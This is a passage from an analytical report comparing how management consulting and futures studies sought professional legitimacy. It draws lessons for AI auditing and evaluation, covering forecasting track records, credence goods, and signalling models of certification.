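David and colleagues argue that the founders of the early firms had to work to make consulting respectable. The founders presented outside advice as the answer to problems that came with social and economic change. They borrowed the standing of recognised kinds of expertise, cultivated ties to social elites, made a show of selflessness and acted together to mark the boundaries of the field. The final version of the study, *Seizing Opportunity in Emerging Fields* (David, Sine and Haveman, 2013), adds that pioneers in a new field must borrow authority from outside because the field has none of its own.

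McKinsey is the clearest link between the two countries. It helped found ACME, the American association of consulting firms, in the 1930s, and its managing director Marvin Bower helped found an American institute for individual consultants in 1968. By then the firm had spent years refusing to join the MCA in London. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, drawing partly on Christopher McKenna's history *The World's Newest Profession* (2006), explain that successful strategy firms came to rely on their own brands and prestigious clients instead of on an association. McKenna described consulting as a quasi-profession but argued in 2007 that it might still become a full one.

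Matthias Kipping, a business historian and one of Kirkpatrick's co-authors, less flatteringly calls the outcome "image professionalism". Maestripieri's *Fragmented fields* (2019) summarises his account as three overlapping waves. From about 1900, consultants based their claim to professionalism on close ties to engineering. From about 1940, the strategy firms modelled themselves on lawyers. From about 1960, as information technology grew, professionalism became purely a way of talking that gave consultants authority and credibility.

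Kipping asks in the title of his 2011 article whether this professionalism was "hollow from the start". In Britain it probably wasn't. The MCA refused Arthur Andersen, a large prospective member, and the IMC kept its examination for several years while membership fell. Associations that cared only about appearances would have avoided both losses. "Hollow" fits the 1990s better, when the MCA kept a code of ethics but changed its central requirement to suit the firms that the old wording had excluded.

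### Growth without control of entry

Consultants did very well without controlling entry to their work, so whether this counts as failure depends partly on whose interests one considers. Oxford Economics' *MCA Annual Industry Report 2026* (2026) doubles the income of the MCA's members, who make up around half of the industry, to estimate that the British consulting market was worth about £21.8 billion in 2025. That compares with about £4 million when the MCA began, an increase far greater than inflation can explain.

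Butler and Collins find it puzzling that the IMC failed by its own criteria, yet the failure doesn't seem to have held consultants back. They prefer to say that the IMC's project drifted into a hybrid form, with professional values surviving inside large commercial firms. Their later article, *Success and failure in professional projects* (2019), compares the IMC with the project managers' association, which fared better, and finds that the two occupations worked in rather similar ways. It concludes that "success" and "failure" are misleading labels for such projects.

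They are right that law and medicine set an unreasonable standard. The growth of consulting also challenges Larson's view, because consultants gained income and status without the protection from competitors that she thought necessary. But growth is poor evidence that clients got good advice. A 1999 survey cited by David and colleagues found that 82% of clients were disappointed with their consultants, yet companies kept hiring consultants. In *How Should We Govern Management Consultancy?*, Sturdy (2020) argues that the quality of consultants' work is very hard to judge because their knowledge is open to interpretation and they often produce results jointly with the client. He adds that the professional bodies cover only a minority of consultants and "lack teeth", and that some large firms' reputations have survived repeated scandals.

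Individual consultants may have done less well than their employers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that giving up on restricted entry could have hurt the material interests of ordinary practitioners, though they did not measure this. Clients also have nowhere independent to complain when each firm oversees its own standards.

Muzio, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Failed Professionalization and Management Consultancy's Image Problem*, go further and link the weak associations to the industry's poor public image. They argue that consulting has no strong, independent body to punish misconduct or answer unfair criticism. They call this argument tentative, and it needs to be, because they also acknowledge that accountants and lawyers attract similar criticism despite having much stronger institutions.

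### The Chartered Management Consultant award

In 2021 the CMI and the MCA launched a qualification for individuals, the Chartered Management Consultant award, which requires at least five years' experience. A firm can have its training programme accredited against the award's list of competencies (Chartered Management Institute, *Chartered Management Consultant Award Overview*, 2021), but the CMI assesses each consultant separately, and completing an accredited programme does not bring the award automatically (Chartered Management Institute, *ChMC FAQs*). Individual assessment is an improvement on the Certified Practice scheme, under which firms vouched for their own staff.

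The award has also achieved part of what the IMC wanted from a charter. The UK government's register of regulated professions lists the title "Chartered Management Consultant" as protected, but it lists no reserved activities, so anyone may still do the work and call themselves a management consultant without the word "chartered". Muzio and colleagues write that the IMC's successor obtained a Royal Charter in 2017, but the register names the CMI as the chartered body. Consultants must stay registered with the CMI and continue their training to keep the title.

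Large firms have been much friendlier to the award than they were to the IMC's examination. The Chartered Management Institute's *Get your consultants accredited* lists EY, PwC and IBM as participants and promotes the scheme to employers largely as a way to attract and keep staff. Firms can build the award on their existing training, whereas the examination threatened their control of training. Consultants who run their own businesses can also apply for the award.

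By July 2026 more than 2,800 consultants held the award, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Consultancy.uk's *Rising exports drove UK consulting industry growth in 2025* (2026). Even as a share of the 57,000 consultants of 2002, that would be about 5%, less than the IMC's share at the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the award is only for experienced consultants and the IMC also admitted beginners. Tibble acknowledges in *The Creation of Chartered Management Consultant* (2024) that it is difficult to promote an industry-wide standard in a field that has never been regulated.

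The best evidence of demand for chartered consultants comes from a survey commissioned by the MCA, which has an interest in the result. Consultancy.uk's *Chartered consulting award passes five-year milestone* (2026) reports that 78% of clients in the survey said they would be more inclined to hire a firm whose consultants were chartered. But clients can say this without having to act on it. Evidence that they regularly turned down well-known firms because their consultants were not chartered would be more convincing.

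### The prediction for AI audit associations

If AI auditing follows the same course, its associations will try to set demanding requirements for individuals, and the large employers will support them while the field needs respectability. The employers will withdraw their support once clients trust their brands, and the associations will respond by accrediting in-house training. How likely this is depends on how many of the four conditions hold.

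In AI certification, the large firms are older than the associations. BSI and Schellman were certifying companies against other standards before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and neither needs an association of AI auditors to find clients. But AI assurance has no equivalent of the four firms that earned three-quarters of British consulting fees in 1956. The hundreds of British providers that Groves and colleagues mention suggest a more scattered field, though the number of companies is weak evidence of how they share the income. An association that established a respected examination before a few employers came to dominate would start from a stronger position than the IMC did.

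Muzio and colleagues distinguish capture by employers, which they find in consulting, from "client capture", in which the buyers of professional work gain control over its content, timing and cost. Client capture is the greater risk for an evaluator such as METR, because the most powerful companies in frontier model testing are the developers being tested. Developers might therefore press an association of evaluators to accept restrictive terms of access, even if no large evaluation firm ever appeared.

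Governments currently take an interest in AI auditing. New York City requires bias audits, and the UK government has backed plans for a consortium to help build an AI assurance profession. This is the biggest difference from consulting, which no law required anyone to buy. But the British government was also interested in consultants in 1948, and its interest faded after the firms formed an association and promised to regulate themselves. New York's law also creates work for auditors without giving their professional associations any authority over it.

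It is too early to say whether the set of large firms in AI auditing will keep changing. Certifiers, specialist companies and nonprofits already do different parts of the work, and the systems they examine change quickly. Entry rules written for firms that audit hiring tools for bias could easily exclude a firm that tests AI agents, much as the MCA's rules excluded accounting and software firms. An association would then have to change its rules or keep the new firms out.

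The several bodies that train or certify AI auditors already compete with one another, but there is no good evidence yet that they are lowering their standards to do so. Rivalry is also the least well-supported part of the British explanation, so the number of bodies is, on its own, a weak reason to expect competition to drive standards down.

On balance, the British case makes corporate professionalism the likelier outcome for AI auditing, unless governments give legal weight to individual qualifications. The evidence up to December 2026 only partly fits that pattern. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 goes to firms, but no AI audit association has visibly followed the British ones in imposing a strict examination and then dropping it under pressure from employers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that some newer occupations may be "born corporate" and never seriously try to restrict entry.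 The certification of AI management systems may be one of them.

The same outcome would probably do more harm in auditing than it did in consulting. A consultant mainly serves the paying client, who can hire someone else after getting bad advice. But job applicants rely on bias audits without commissioning them or choosing the auditor. A famous brand may satisfy the employer who needs the audit without protecting the applicants. For the same reason, changing "independent" to "objective" would matter more in an auditors' code than it did in the MCA's. New York's rules currently require both objective judgement and financial independence. If an association of AI auditors kept the objectivity requirement but dropped the ban on financial ties, it would repeat the MCA's concession.

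## Futures studies: seeking legitimacy without an agreed body of knowledge

Futurists have a harder version of the consultants' problem, because their clients may wait decades to find out whether the advice was any good. Futures studies, which many practitioners now call foresight, is the study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Futurists survey experts, write scenarios and run workshops for governments and companies. Like consultants, they need no licence. They first presented their work as a new science and later tried to organise it as a profession. A mostly separate group of forecasters instead let other people score their predictions.

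### RAND and the Delphi method

In 1964 Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon of RAND, a research organisation that grew out of American military work in the Second World War, presented what they considered a general theory of prediction. Helmer boasted that it would let people deal with social and political problems as confidently as with problems in physics. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012), the historian Jenny Andersson attributes this confidence mainly to the apparent success of one technique, the Delphi method.

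In a Delphi study, the organisers send a panel of experts the same questions, such as whether a technology will arrive and in what year. They send back a summary of the answers, and the experts may revise theirs in light of the majority view. The organisers repeat this until opinions have more or less settled. Panel members usually answer anonymously, so reputation has less influence than it would in a meeting. RAND's questions covered mining on the moon, the chemical control of ageing, and computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence. A quarter of the experts thought a nuclear war highly probable.

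This is a sensible way to find out what experts think, but the results are only as good as the experts' intuitions. Andersson observes that the researchers treated convergence of opinion as accuracy. Experts can also converge because they have all read the same books, or because those in the minority get tired of defending their views. The only way to tell whether the predictions are accurate is to record them and later compare them with what happened.

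### Prediction or critique

Several European futurists disliked forecasting. Ossip Flechtheim, a political scientist who coined the word "futurology" in exile in New York, thought it was deeply conservative because it projected the destructive trends of the present into the future. Robert Jungk, a West German journalist, compared the American forecasters to cowboys. Critics also objected that the Delphi study had estimated the probability of nuclear war without addressing whether such a war was desirable. By the end of the 1960s this critical strand had become known as futures studies, and the plural stood for the principle that more than one future is possible.

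Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, who founded the organisation Mankind 2000 in 1968, complained in print that governments, armed forces and large companies had commissioned and financed at least four-fifths of the work in the field.

The World Futures Studies Federation grew out of Mankind 2000 in the early 1970s. Its founders admitted both individuals and institutions and made it a principle to accept differing perspectives on the future, partly so that forecasters could join, though the RAND group stayed out. The principle helped people from both sides of the Cold War to meet, but it made an agreed body of knowledge very hard to build. Futurists disagreed about what counted as good work, so a common exam would have been hard to mark. Some thought good work meant accurate prediction. Others agreed with the French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel that there are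 no facts about the future, and they valued work that helped people imagine and choose something better.

### Why vagueness can pay

*The Future Factory*, Andersson's 2019 essay in the newsletter *economic sociology*, says that futurism "struck a deal with an exploding market for paid advice" in the 1980s and 1990s. It argues that the very looseness of futurists' claims to knowledge seems to give them a particular kind of influence.

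Companies and governments have to commit money long before they know what will happen, and they do better if other people's plans fit with theirs. A persuasive picture of the future helps them coordinate. Nobody can refute the picture at the time, and if enough influential people act on it, they may make it come true. For instance, carmakers who believe all their rivals will switch to electric cars have a good reason to switch too. So a futurist can have influence without being accurate, and precise claims are riskier to sell because events might contradict them.

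Vagueness can also widen a futurist's market. Andersson quotes a novel about a futurist who can address a pesticide manufacturer one day and organic farmers the next, and get a standing ovation from both. She writes that most futurists she met during her research were more boring, but several were like him.

Her essay draws on interviews and historical research and does not measure anyone's influence. Futurists often complain that they have too little influence. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, writes in a chapter of *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies 2020* (Slaughter and Hines, 2020) that many organisations plan for the future without consulting futurists, and that some planners avoided the word "foresight" because it had a bad name. Loose claims may therefore help a few gifted speakers while damaging the reputation of everyone else with the same title.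 An AI auditor who calls a system "trustworthy" without saying what would count as evidence against it could damage other auditors' reputations in the same way.

### The attempt to become a profession

Practitioners founded the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) in 2002, aiming for a "credible profession". To decide who counted as a professional futurist, the APF considered whether people earned their living from the work, along with their writing, speaking and education.

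Two futurists, Jay Gary and Heiko von der Gracht, later used the field's own method, the Delphi survey, to study its prospects. They asked 142 respondents from every continent what professional foresight would look like in 2030, using software that immediately showed respondents how their answers compared with everyone else's. The respondents were divided over certification. Nobody knew how many professional futurists there were, so it was also unclear how well the respondents represented them.

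In 2013 Hines and Jeff Gold tested foresight against sociologists' criteria for a profession, and Hines updated the test in his 2020 chapter. The percentages below come from the futurist Verne Wheelwright's older survey of 300 people, drawn from two futurist organisations and the graduates of Houston's degree programme.

| Criterion | Does foresight meet it? | Hines's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | Yes | 57% thought their own practice met this criterion |
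| Autonomy | No | Only 30% felt they had it in their dealings with clients |
| Authority and a sheltered position in the labour market | No | Official American and British statistics do not list futurist as an occupation |
| Commitment to doing good | No | 65% claimed it for themselves, but the field has not agreed on it |
| Qualifying credentials | No | Futurists have not agreed on certification |
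| Sense of community | Yes | 66% agreed |
| Code of ethics | No | 61% saw a need for one, but neither the APF nor the World Futures Studies Federation had adopted one |
| Professional standards | No | 62% saw a need for them |
| Professional association | Yes | The APF |
| An agreed name | No | 41% preferred not to be called futurists |

Futurists could meet all three criteria marked "yes" without anyone else's agreement. Even the first "yes" is generous. Although 57% of practitioners believe they have specialised knowledge, this is weak evidence that they share any, and Hines himself reports no consensus on the field's name, definition or boundaries. He does point out that sociology also had little respectability in its early years.

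The APF then set up a task force of 23 members, who produced 16 recommendations. The central one was a competency model, a description of what a professional futurist should be able to do. A team of four, from the United States, Germany and Australia, went through eight versions before they were satisfied. The result has six core competencies:

- **Framing** means defining the question and its context.
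- **Scanning** means looking for signs of change.
- **Futuring** means describing a likely future and some alternatives.
- **Visioning** means choosing a preferred future and committing to it.
- **Designing** means making prototypes that help people explore or reach it.
- **Adapting** means helping an organisation to develop and revise its strategy.

The third competency, futuring, was originally called "forecasting". The team replaced the word because its European members objected strongly to it, though futuring still includes forecasting a likely future. Half a century after Jungk complained about cowboys, futurists still could not agree to list prediction as a core skill.

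The competency model doesn't exclude anyone from the work. The team presented it as a benchmark for people to adapt and wanted to "build bridges between disciplines, not walls". The aim is attractive, but Freidson's kind of professionalism requires some exclusion. AI auditors could agree on a similar list fairly quickly. It would be useful for training and recruitment, but it would not show a client which auditors are good at what it lists.

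Futurists have also accredited their first graduate programmes, according to Hines. Accreditation may help employers more than the model does, because it distinguishes some graduates from others. But only about a dozen graduate programmes in foresight existed worldwide when Hines wrote his 2020 chapter, and many people who decided against Houston's told the university they were unsure of their career prospects. Larson would have expected this, since the degree doesn't protect its holders from competitors without one. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, still calls foresight a relatively young discipline that relies heavily on practitioners.

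### "McKinseyization"

In 2003 the APF wrote scenarios about the future of futures work itself. Hines describes one, which members called "McKinseyization", in which other fields adopt the futurists' tools and the futurists gradually fade away. For example, a strategy firm that already advises a company's board could add scenario planning to its services without hiring anyone who calls themselves a futurist. The association's early scenarios also included a "lifeboat" future, in which the field fails to distinguish itself from others and people use watered-down versions of its methods, sometimes harmfully.

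These fears were reasonable. Shell, an oil company, made scenario planning famous in the 1970s, and strategic planners, risk analysts and technology forecasters all study the future under other titles. In Abbott's terms, futurists had tools but no theory strong enough to support a claim to them. Hines is fairly optimistic that the field has avoided being absorbed, and he credits patient work such as the competency model. But the field's survival is weak evidence that he is right, because a small association could easily outlast most of the demand for its members' work.

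When others absorb an occupation's methods, the occupation suffers more than its clients, who may be happy to get a useful method from someone they already trust. But clients are harmed too when the new users leave out the difficult parts. AI evaluators face the same risk because they publish many of their tests. A large consulting firm could run a published test on a client's model and report the score, but might not recognise when a low score came from a badly prepared test.

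### The argument over testable theory

Fergnani and Chermack (2021), in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, blame futurists' own norms and beliefs for the field's failure to join the social sciences. They call the norms "self-sabotaging" because these norms discourage scientific theory about how foresight works in organisations. Such a theory might explain when and why a scenario workshop changes managers' decisions, and researchers could then look for cases that contradict it. The paper gives nine reasons for the resistance and recommends changes for authors, journal editors and practitioners.

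Others have made similar complaints about the evidence. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness. *Theory of and within foresight* reports, based on experience reviewing for journals and conferences, that mainstream foresight has relatively weak links to theory. *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, a commentary from the forecasting side, says it is still unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories.

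The charge drew ten commentaries. Minkkinen (2021), in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*, welcomed the call for more rigour. Hodgkinson (2021), in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method) is necessary*, agreed with much of the diagnosis but doubted that appeals would help. He recalls that when he urged practitioners at a futures conference to use scientific methods to learn which of their tools worked, a well-known participant's reaction shocked much of the audience. Applied psychology and management have the same gap between researchers and practitioners, and years of appeals have not closed it. Hodgkinson would rather have the two groups design and test tools together.

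Incentives probably explain part of the resistance to testing. A famous futurist with plenty of clients has little to gain if a favourite method passes a test and a lot to lose if it fails. Established AI auditors will be in the same position if clients start hiring them for their reputations.

In *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods*, Cairns (2021) raised a more fundamental objection. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, he questioned whether everyone in the field understands science as a search for relationships between variables. In *The reception of theory in futures and foresight*, Rowland and Spaniol (2021) noted that Fergnani and Chermack had relied on two well-known articles from a 1995 exchange about what theory is, but left out the third, by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. DiMaggio had argued that there is more than one kind of good theory and that a theory's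 success depends partly on how readers receive it.

Cairns and DiMaggio have a point, because a study of how people imagine the future can be good scholarship without testing any variables. But a consultant who sells a workshop by promising better decisions is making a causal claim, and clients are entitled to evidence for it. Sceptics reply that organisations are too complex for experiments, since many causes interact and no two companies are alike. Derbyshire and colleagues accept the complexity but argue that researchers can still test parts of the process and then see whether the same idea holds in different settings.

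### Forecasters who publish their scores

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement made it unclear what "expert" meant. Tetlock responded by asking people for forecasts that he could later compare with events.

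Forecasters answer questions with a clear outcome and a deadline, and give each outcome a probability. A common way to mark them is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so the rule discourages them from overstating or understating their confidence.

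One good score could easily be luck, so a forecaster's average over many questions matters most. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, only considers people for certification as a "Superforecaster" after they have forecast at least 100 questions on its public site, according to the company's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The company has a commercial interest in the Superforecaster title, but the certificate depends on how often a person was right, which no list of competencies can show.

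Scoring covers only part of what futurists do, because nobody can yet score a scenario for 2050, and helping a town decide what it wants is not a prediction. But a scenario can include predictions with earlier dates. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress published in 2025, included many. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

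### Does a good record carry over to AI?

A good record in forecasting elections and wars has been a poor guide to who will forecast AI well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

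Todd predicted faster progress than most. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, but two were much too low. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. AI researchers also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

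The timing of Todd's review makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. He wrote in October, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast could already have proved too slow by October, but it was too early for almost any to have proved too fast. Most of the misses also follow from one mistake about the overall pace of AI, so they are not independent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

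A tournament from 2022 gives better evidence, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. But on four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. That forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

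Some AI forecasts have been quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey put FrontierMath at 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but adds that some experts see no special problem.

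Buyers of forecasts about AI should therefore ask for a record on AI, preferably over the same length of time as the forecast. Even such a record may have limits. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the scores could not show whose fears about the next century were more reasonable.

### What AI evaluators can and can't check

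AI evaluators are in a much better position than futurists because many of their results arrive within hours and other people can check them. A computer can verify the answers to FrontierMath's problems. Evaluators can also rerun a model with one change, such as switching off a safeguard, whereas a futurist can't observe the 1970s without the oil crisis.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned to collect new ones.

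In August a forum user recalculated the results and published the method and code. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market's own estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters with enough results to test had beaten that estimate, after allowing for some of the 527 entrants looking good by luck. The best AI system and the superforecasters both came close. An outsider without a credential had checked a leading institute's claim within weeks. The recalculation could not settle Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork, which would need a new experiment.

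Other claims in AI evaluation are much harder to check. A finding that a model can't do a dangerous task is always weaker than a finding that it can, because one success proves the ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave the model poor instructions or too little time. A score also has to stand for something outside the test. METR can measure how long a software task a model can complete, but inferring from that how much harm the model could do in the world is a judgement, and nobody has a long list of past cases to check it against.

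Evaluators' successes may be invisible too. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model would help criminals, and the developer delays the release and adds safeguards. If no harm follows, either the warning worked or the danger was never real. Alexander describes a similar problem with "if" questions, since only one branch happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with a single change. AI evaluators can rerun a model this way, but they can't rerun what happens in the society that uses it.

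The history of futures studies suggests that buyers will judge claims they can't check by the speaker's reputation and how persuasive the story is. An honest evaluator with an excellent record of measuring what models can do could easily encourage buyers to place the same trust in its predictions about catastrophe, even though that record is little evidence of their accuracy.

Secrecy makes it harder to build any record. Hines complains that much of the best foresight work is confidential, and he suggests agreeing in advance to publish it after some years. Evaluators with confidential contracts could ask developers for the same agreement. They could also attach dated predictions to their judgements about risk, for example that users will find a way around a particular safeguard within three months. Most such predictions would be about less interesting matters than the risk of catastrophe,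 but after a few years clients could see whose judgement had been good.

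## How buyers judge competence: certificates, brands and track records

A company that hires an AI auditor usually lacks the staff to check the work by repeating the audit. It therefore looks for signs of competence, such as a certificate, a well-known firm's name or a recommendation from someone it trusts. Economists have studied markets like this since the early 1970s, and their models help explain when such signs indicate competence and when they only add to the cost.

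### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as shirts, before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, only after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repair is a common example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty.

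*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers still worry after paying that the expert charged for work nobody did or did work nobody needed. An AI auditor could cheat a client in either way. The most dangerous failure, though, is doing too little work, because the client can't tell a careless auditor's clean report from a careful auditor's.

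Many clients don't know what they need. An employer may know that New York requires a bias audit but not whether anyone should also test the tool's accuracy. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) treats this problem as a separate strand of research.

AI audits are only partly credence goods. Anyone with the data can recompute the impact ratios in a New York bias audit. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor was right to trust the data, or what a better auditor would have found. Some audit failures come to light when a system that passed goes badly wrong, but this can take years, and even good auditors miss some faults.

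### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how badly a market can work when only the sellers know the quality. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't see the quality, so all the cars have the same price.

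At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they refuse to pay 1. At a price of 0.6, the average falls to 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to buyers, and they refuse again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

Real markets seldom disappear, but good sellers may leave them. A careful AI audit takes longer than a careless one, and people who can do it well could often earn more building AI systems. If clients pay the same for both kinds of audit, some of the best auditors will leave and the average audit will get worse. Akerlof adds that sellers in such a market have little reason to improve, because good work mainly helps the reputation of the whole group.

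Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certificates as institutions that reduce buyers' uncertainty about quality. Guarantees would be hard to write for AI audits, because the parties would have to agree in advance which later failures a competent auditor should have prevented. Akerlof also warned that such private institutions tend to be large and can concentrate power, as the biggest consulting firms did in Britain.

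### Spence's signalling model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when employers can trust a mark of competence. In the model, employers can't observe how productive applicants are, but they can observe signals, which are characteristics that applicants can change by spending time, effort or money. Education is the main example. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones have to spend less to get it. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to get it, and employers learn nothing from it.

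The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded Akerlof and Spence a share of the Nobel prize in economics and credited them with transforming how economists think about markets. Their work applies to auditors, as a small example shows.

Suppose a competent auditor's work is worth 100 to a client and an incompetent auditor's is worth 40. Clients believe certified auditors are competent and others aren't, so they pay certified auditors 100 and others 40. The certificate costs a competent auditor 30 and an incompetent one 70, because the incompetent one has to study longer and resit the examination.

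| | Competent auditor | Incompetent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Without it | 40 | 40 |
| Best choice | Buy it | Don't buy it |

Only competent auditors buy the certificate, so clients who believe that certified auditors are competent turn out to be right. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming. A certified auditor earns 60 more than an uncertified one, so the certificate distinguishes competent auditors from incompetent ones as long as it costs the competent less than 60 and the incompetent more.

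Now suppose that the certifier makes the course easier, perhaps to sell more places, and the costs fall to 10 and 20. An incompetent auditor can now make 80 with the certificate and only 40 without it, so everyone buys it. If half of all auditors are competent, the work of a certified auditor is worth on average:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

The fee therefore settles at 70, and clients learn nothing from the certificate. Auditors still have to buy it, because clients offer 40 to anyone without one. After paying for it, competent auditors keep 60 and incompetent ones keep 50. If the certificate didn't exist, clients would pay every auditor 70, and the auditors would keep all of it.

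The harder certificate leaves competent auditors with 70, exactly what they would earn in a market with no certificate. If 60% of auditors were competent, the fee in that market would be 76, and the competent ones would be better off without the certificate. Spence's own example, about education, shows the same problem. A range of entry requirements would separate the two groups equally well, and the higher ones only leave the able group worse off. A tougher examination is therefore not always better. A good one takes little time and money for competent people to pass, but a great deal for everyone else.

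Spence's model fits AI auditing imperfectly. He assumed that employers learn how good their recruits are after hiring them, which would bring the fee down from 100 to 70. Clients of AI auditors often don't learn how good their auditors are, so they could go on paying 100 for years for a certificate that every auditor has.

The example also assumes that clients want competence, but an employer who only needs a report that satisfies New York's law may see no reason to pay more for a better auditor. If certified auditors earned less than 30 extra, even competent auditors would not seek the certificate. British consultants reacted similarly to their institute's examination, which took effort and gave them no work that others couldn't do.

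A certificate can also sort people by the wrong ability. Spence notes that some abilities may make a signal easier to acquire while others do not. An exam on AI regulation is easier for people who remember rules well, but they may not be good at finding faults in a model.

### Brands, elite graduates and referrals

Management consultants have mostly done without certificates, so their clients have had to rely on other signs of quality. In *Rationality and Its Symbols*, Armbrüster (2004) places consulting between experience goods and credence goods, because clients can hardly measure a project's success even after it ends. He argues that leading firms therefore need to symbolise a rational approach to business as well as deliver analysis.

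Armbrüster's main example is the case interview, in which an applicant for a consulting job works through a business problem in front of the interviewer. He doubts that it is a valid way to select the best performers. In his account, it helps the firms by making them look rational to the business world and by drawing recruits into the consulting culture.

Firms also recruit from universities that their clients admire. For *Elitism in Strategy Consulting*, Mavridopoulou and O'Mahoney (2020) interviewed 18 people from top consultancies, including partners, recruiters and former staff. Interviewees commonly saw elite universities as a stamp of quality for the firm's services, especially when junior consultants had no relevant experience to show. One consultant contrasted having "a person from Harvard" with having "a person from Swansea". Only a couple of interviewees argued that prestigious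 universities taught skills that others did not.

They gave other reasons for recruiting from a few universities: it is an easy way to shorten a long list of applicants, interviewers tend to like people with their own background, and firms want consultants they can leave alone with a client. The researchers found their small sample through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so it is better evidence of how these firms reason than of how often they reason that way.

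An Oxford degree meets Spence's condition to some extent, because less able people find it harder to get one. But people from poorer families also find it harder, so a client who relies on the degree selects partly for class. Mavridopoulou and O'Mahoney cite evidence that educational background barely predicts performance at work, and recommend that firms use cognitive and behavioural tests instead.

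For AI evaluators, a previous job at a leading AI developer may influence buyers in the same way as a degree from a famous university. The job is probably better evidence of technical skill than the degree, since the developers compete hard for good researchers, but it is no evidence of independence.

Akerlof points out that a brand can protect buyers because they can stop buying from it if the quality is bad. He observes that chain restaurants in the United States most often appear on highways between cities, where few customers know the local alternatives. A company buying its first AI audit is in a similar position, and a big accounting firm is an obvious choice. But a client may never learn that an audit was poor, whereas diners can tell when a meal is bad, so the client may have no reason to switch firms. A reputation earned by checking financial accounts is also weak evidence of skill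 in testing language models.

Personal recommendations matter a great deal in consulting. Armbrüster and Glückler (2003), in *Bridging Uncertainty in Management Consulting*, emphasise trust and "networked reputation", which is what clients hear about a firm through their own contacts. Glückler (2005), in *Making embeddedness work*, found that trust and reputation mattered more than price when foreign consultancies entered the markets in London, Frankfurt and Madrid. Most entered through lasting relationships with existing clients and through referrals, which also brought in most of their local clients.

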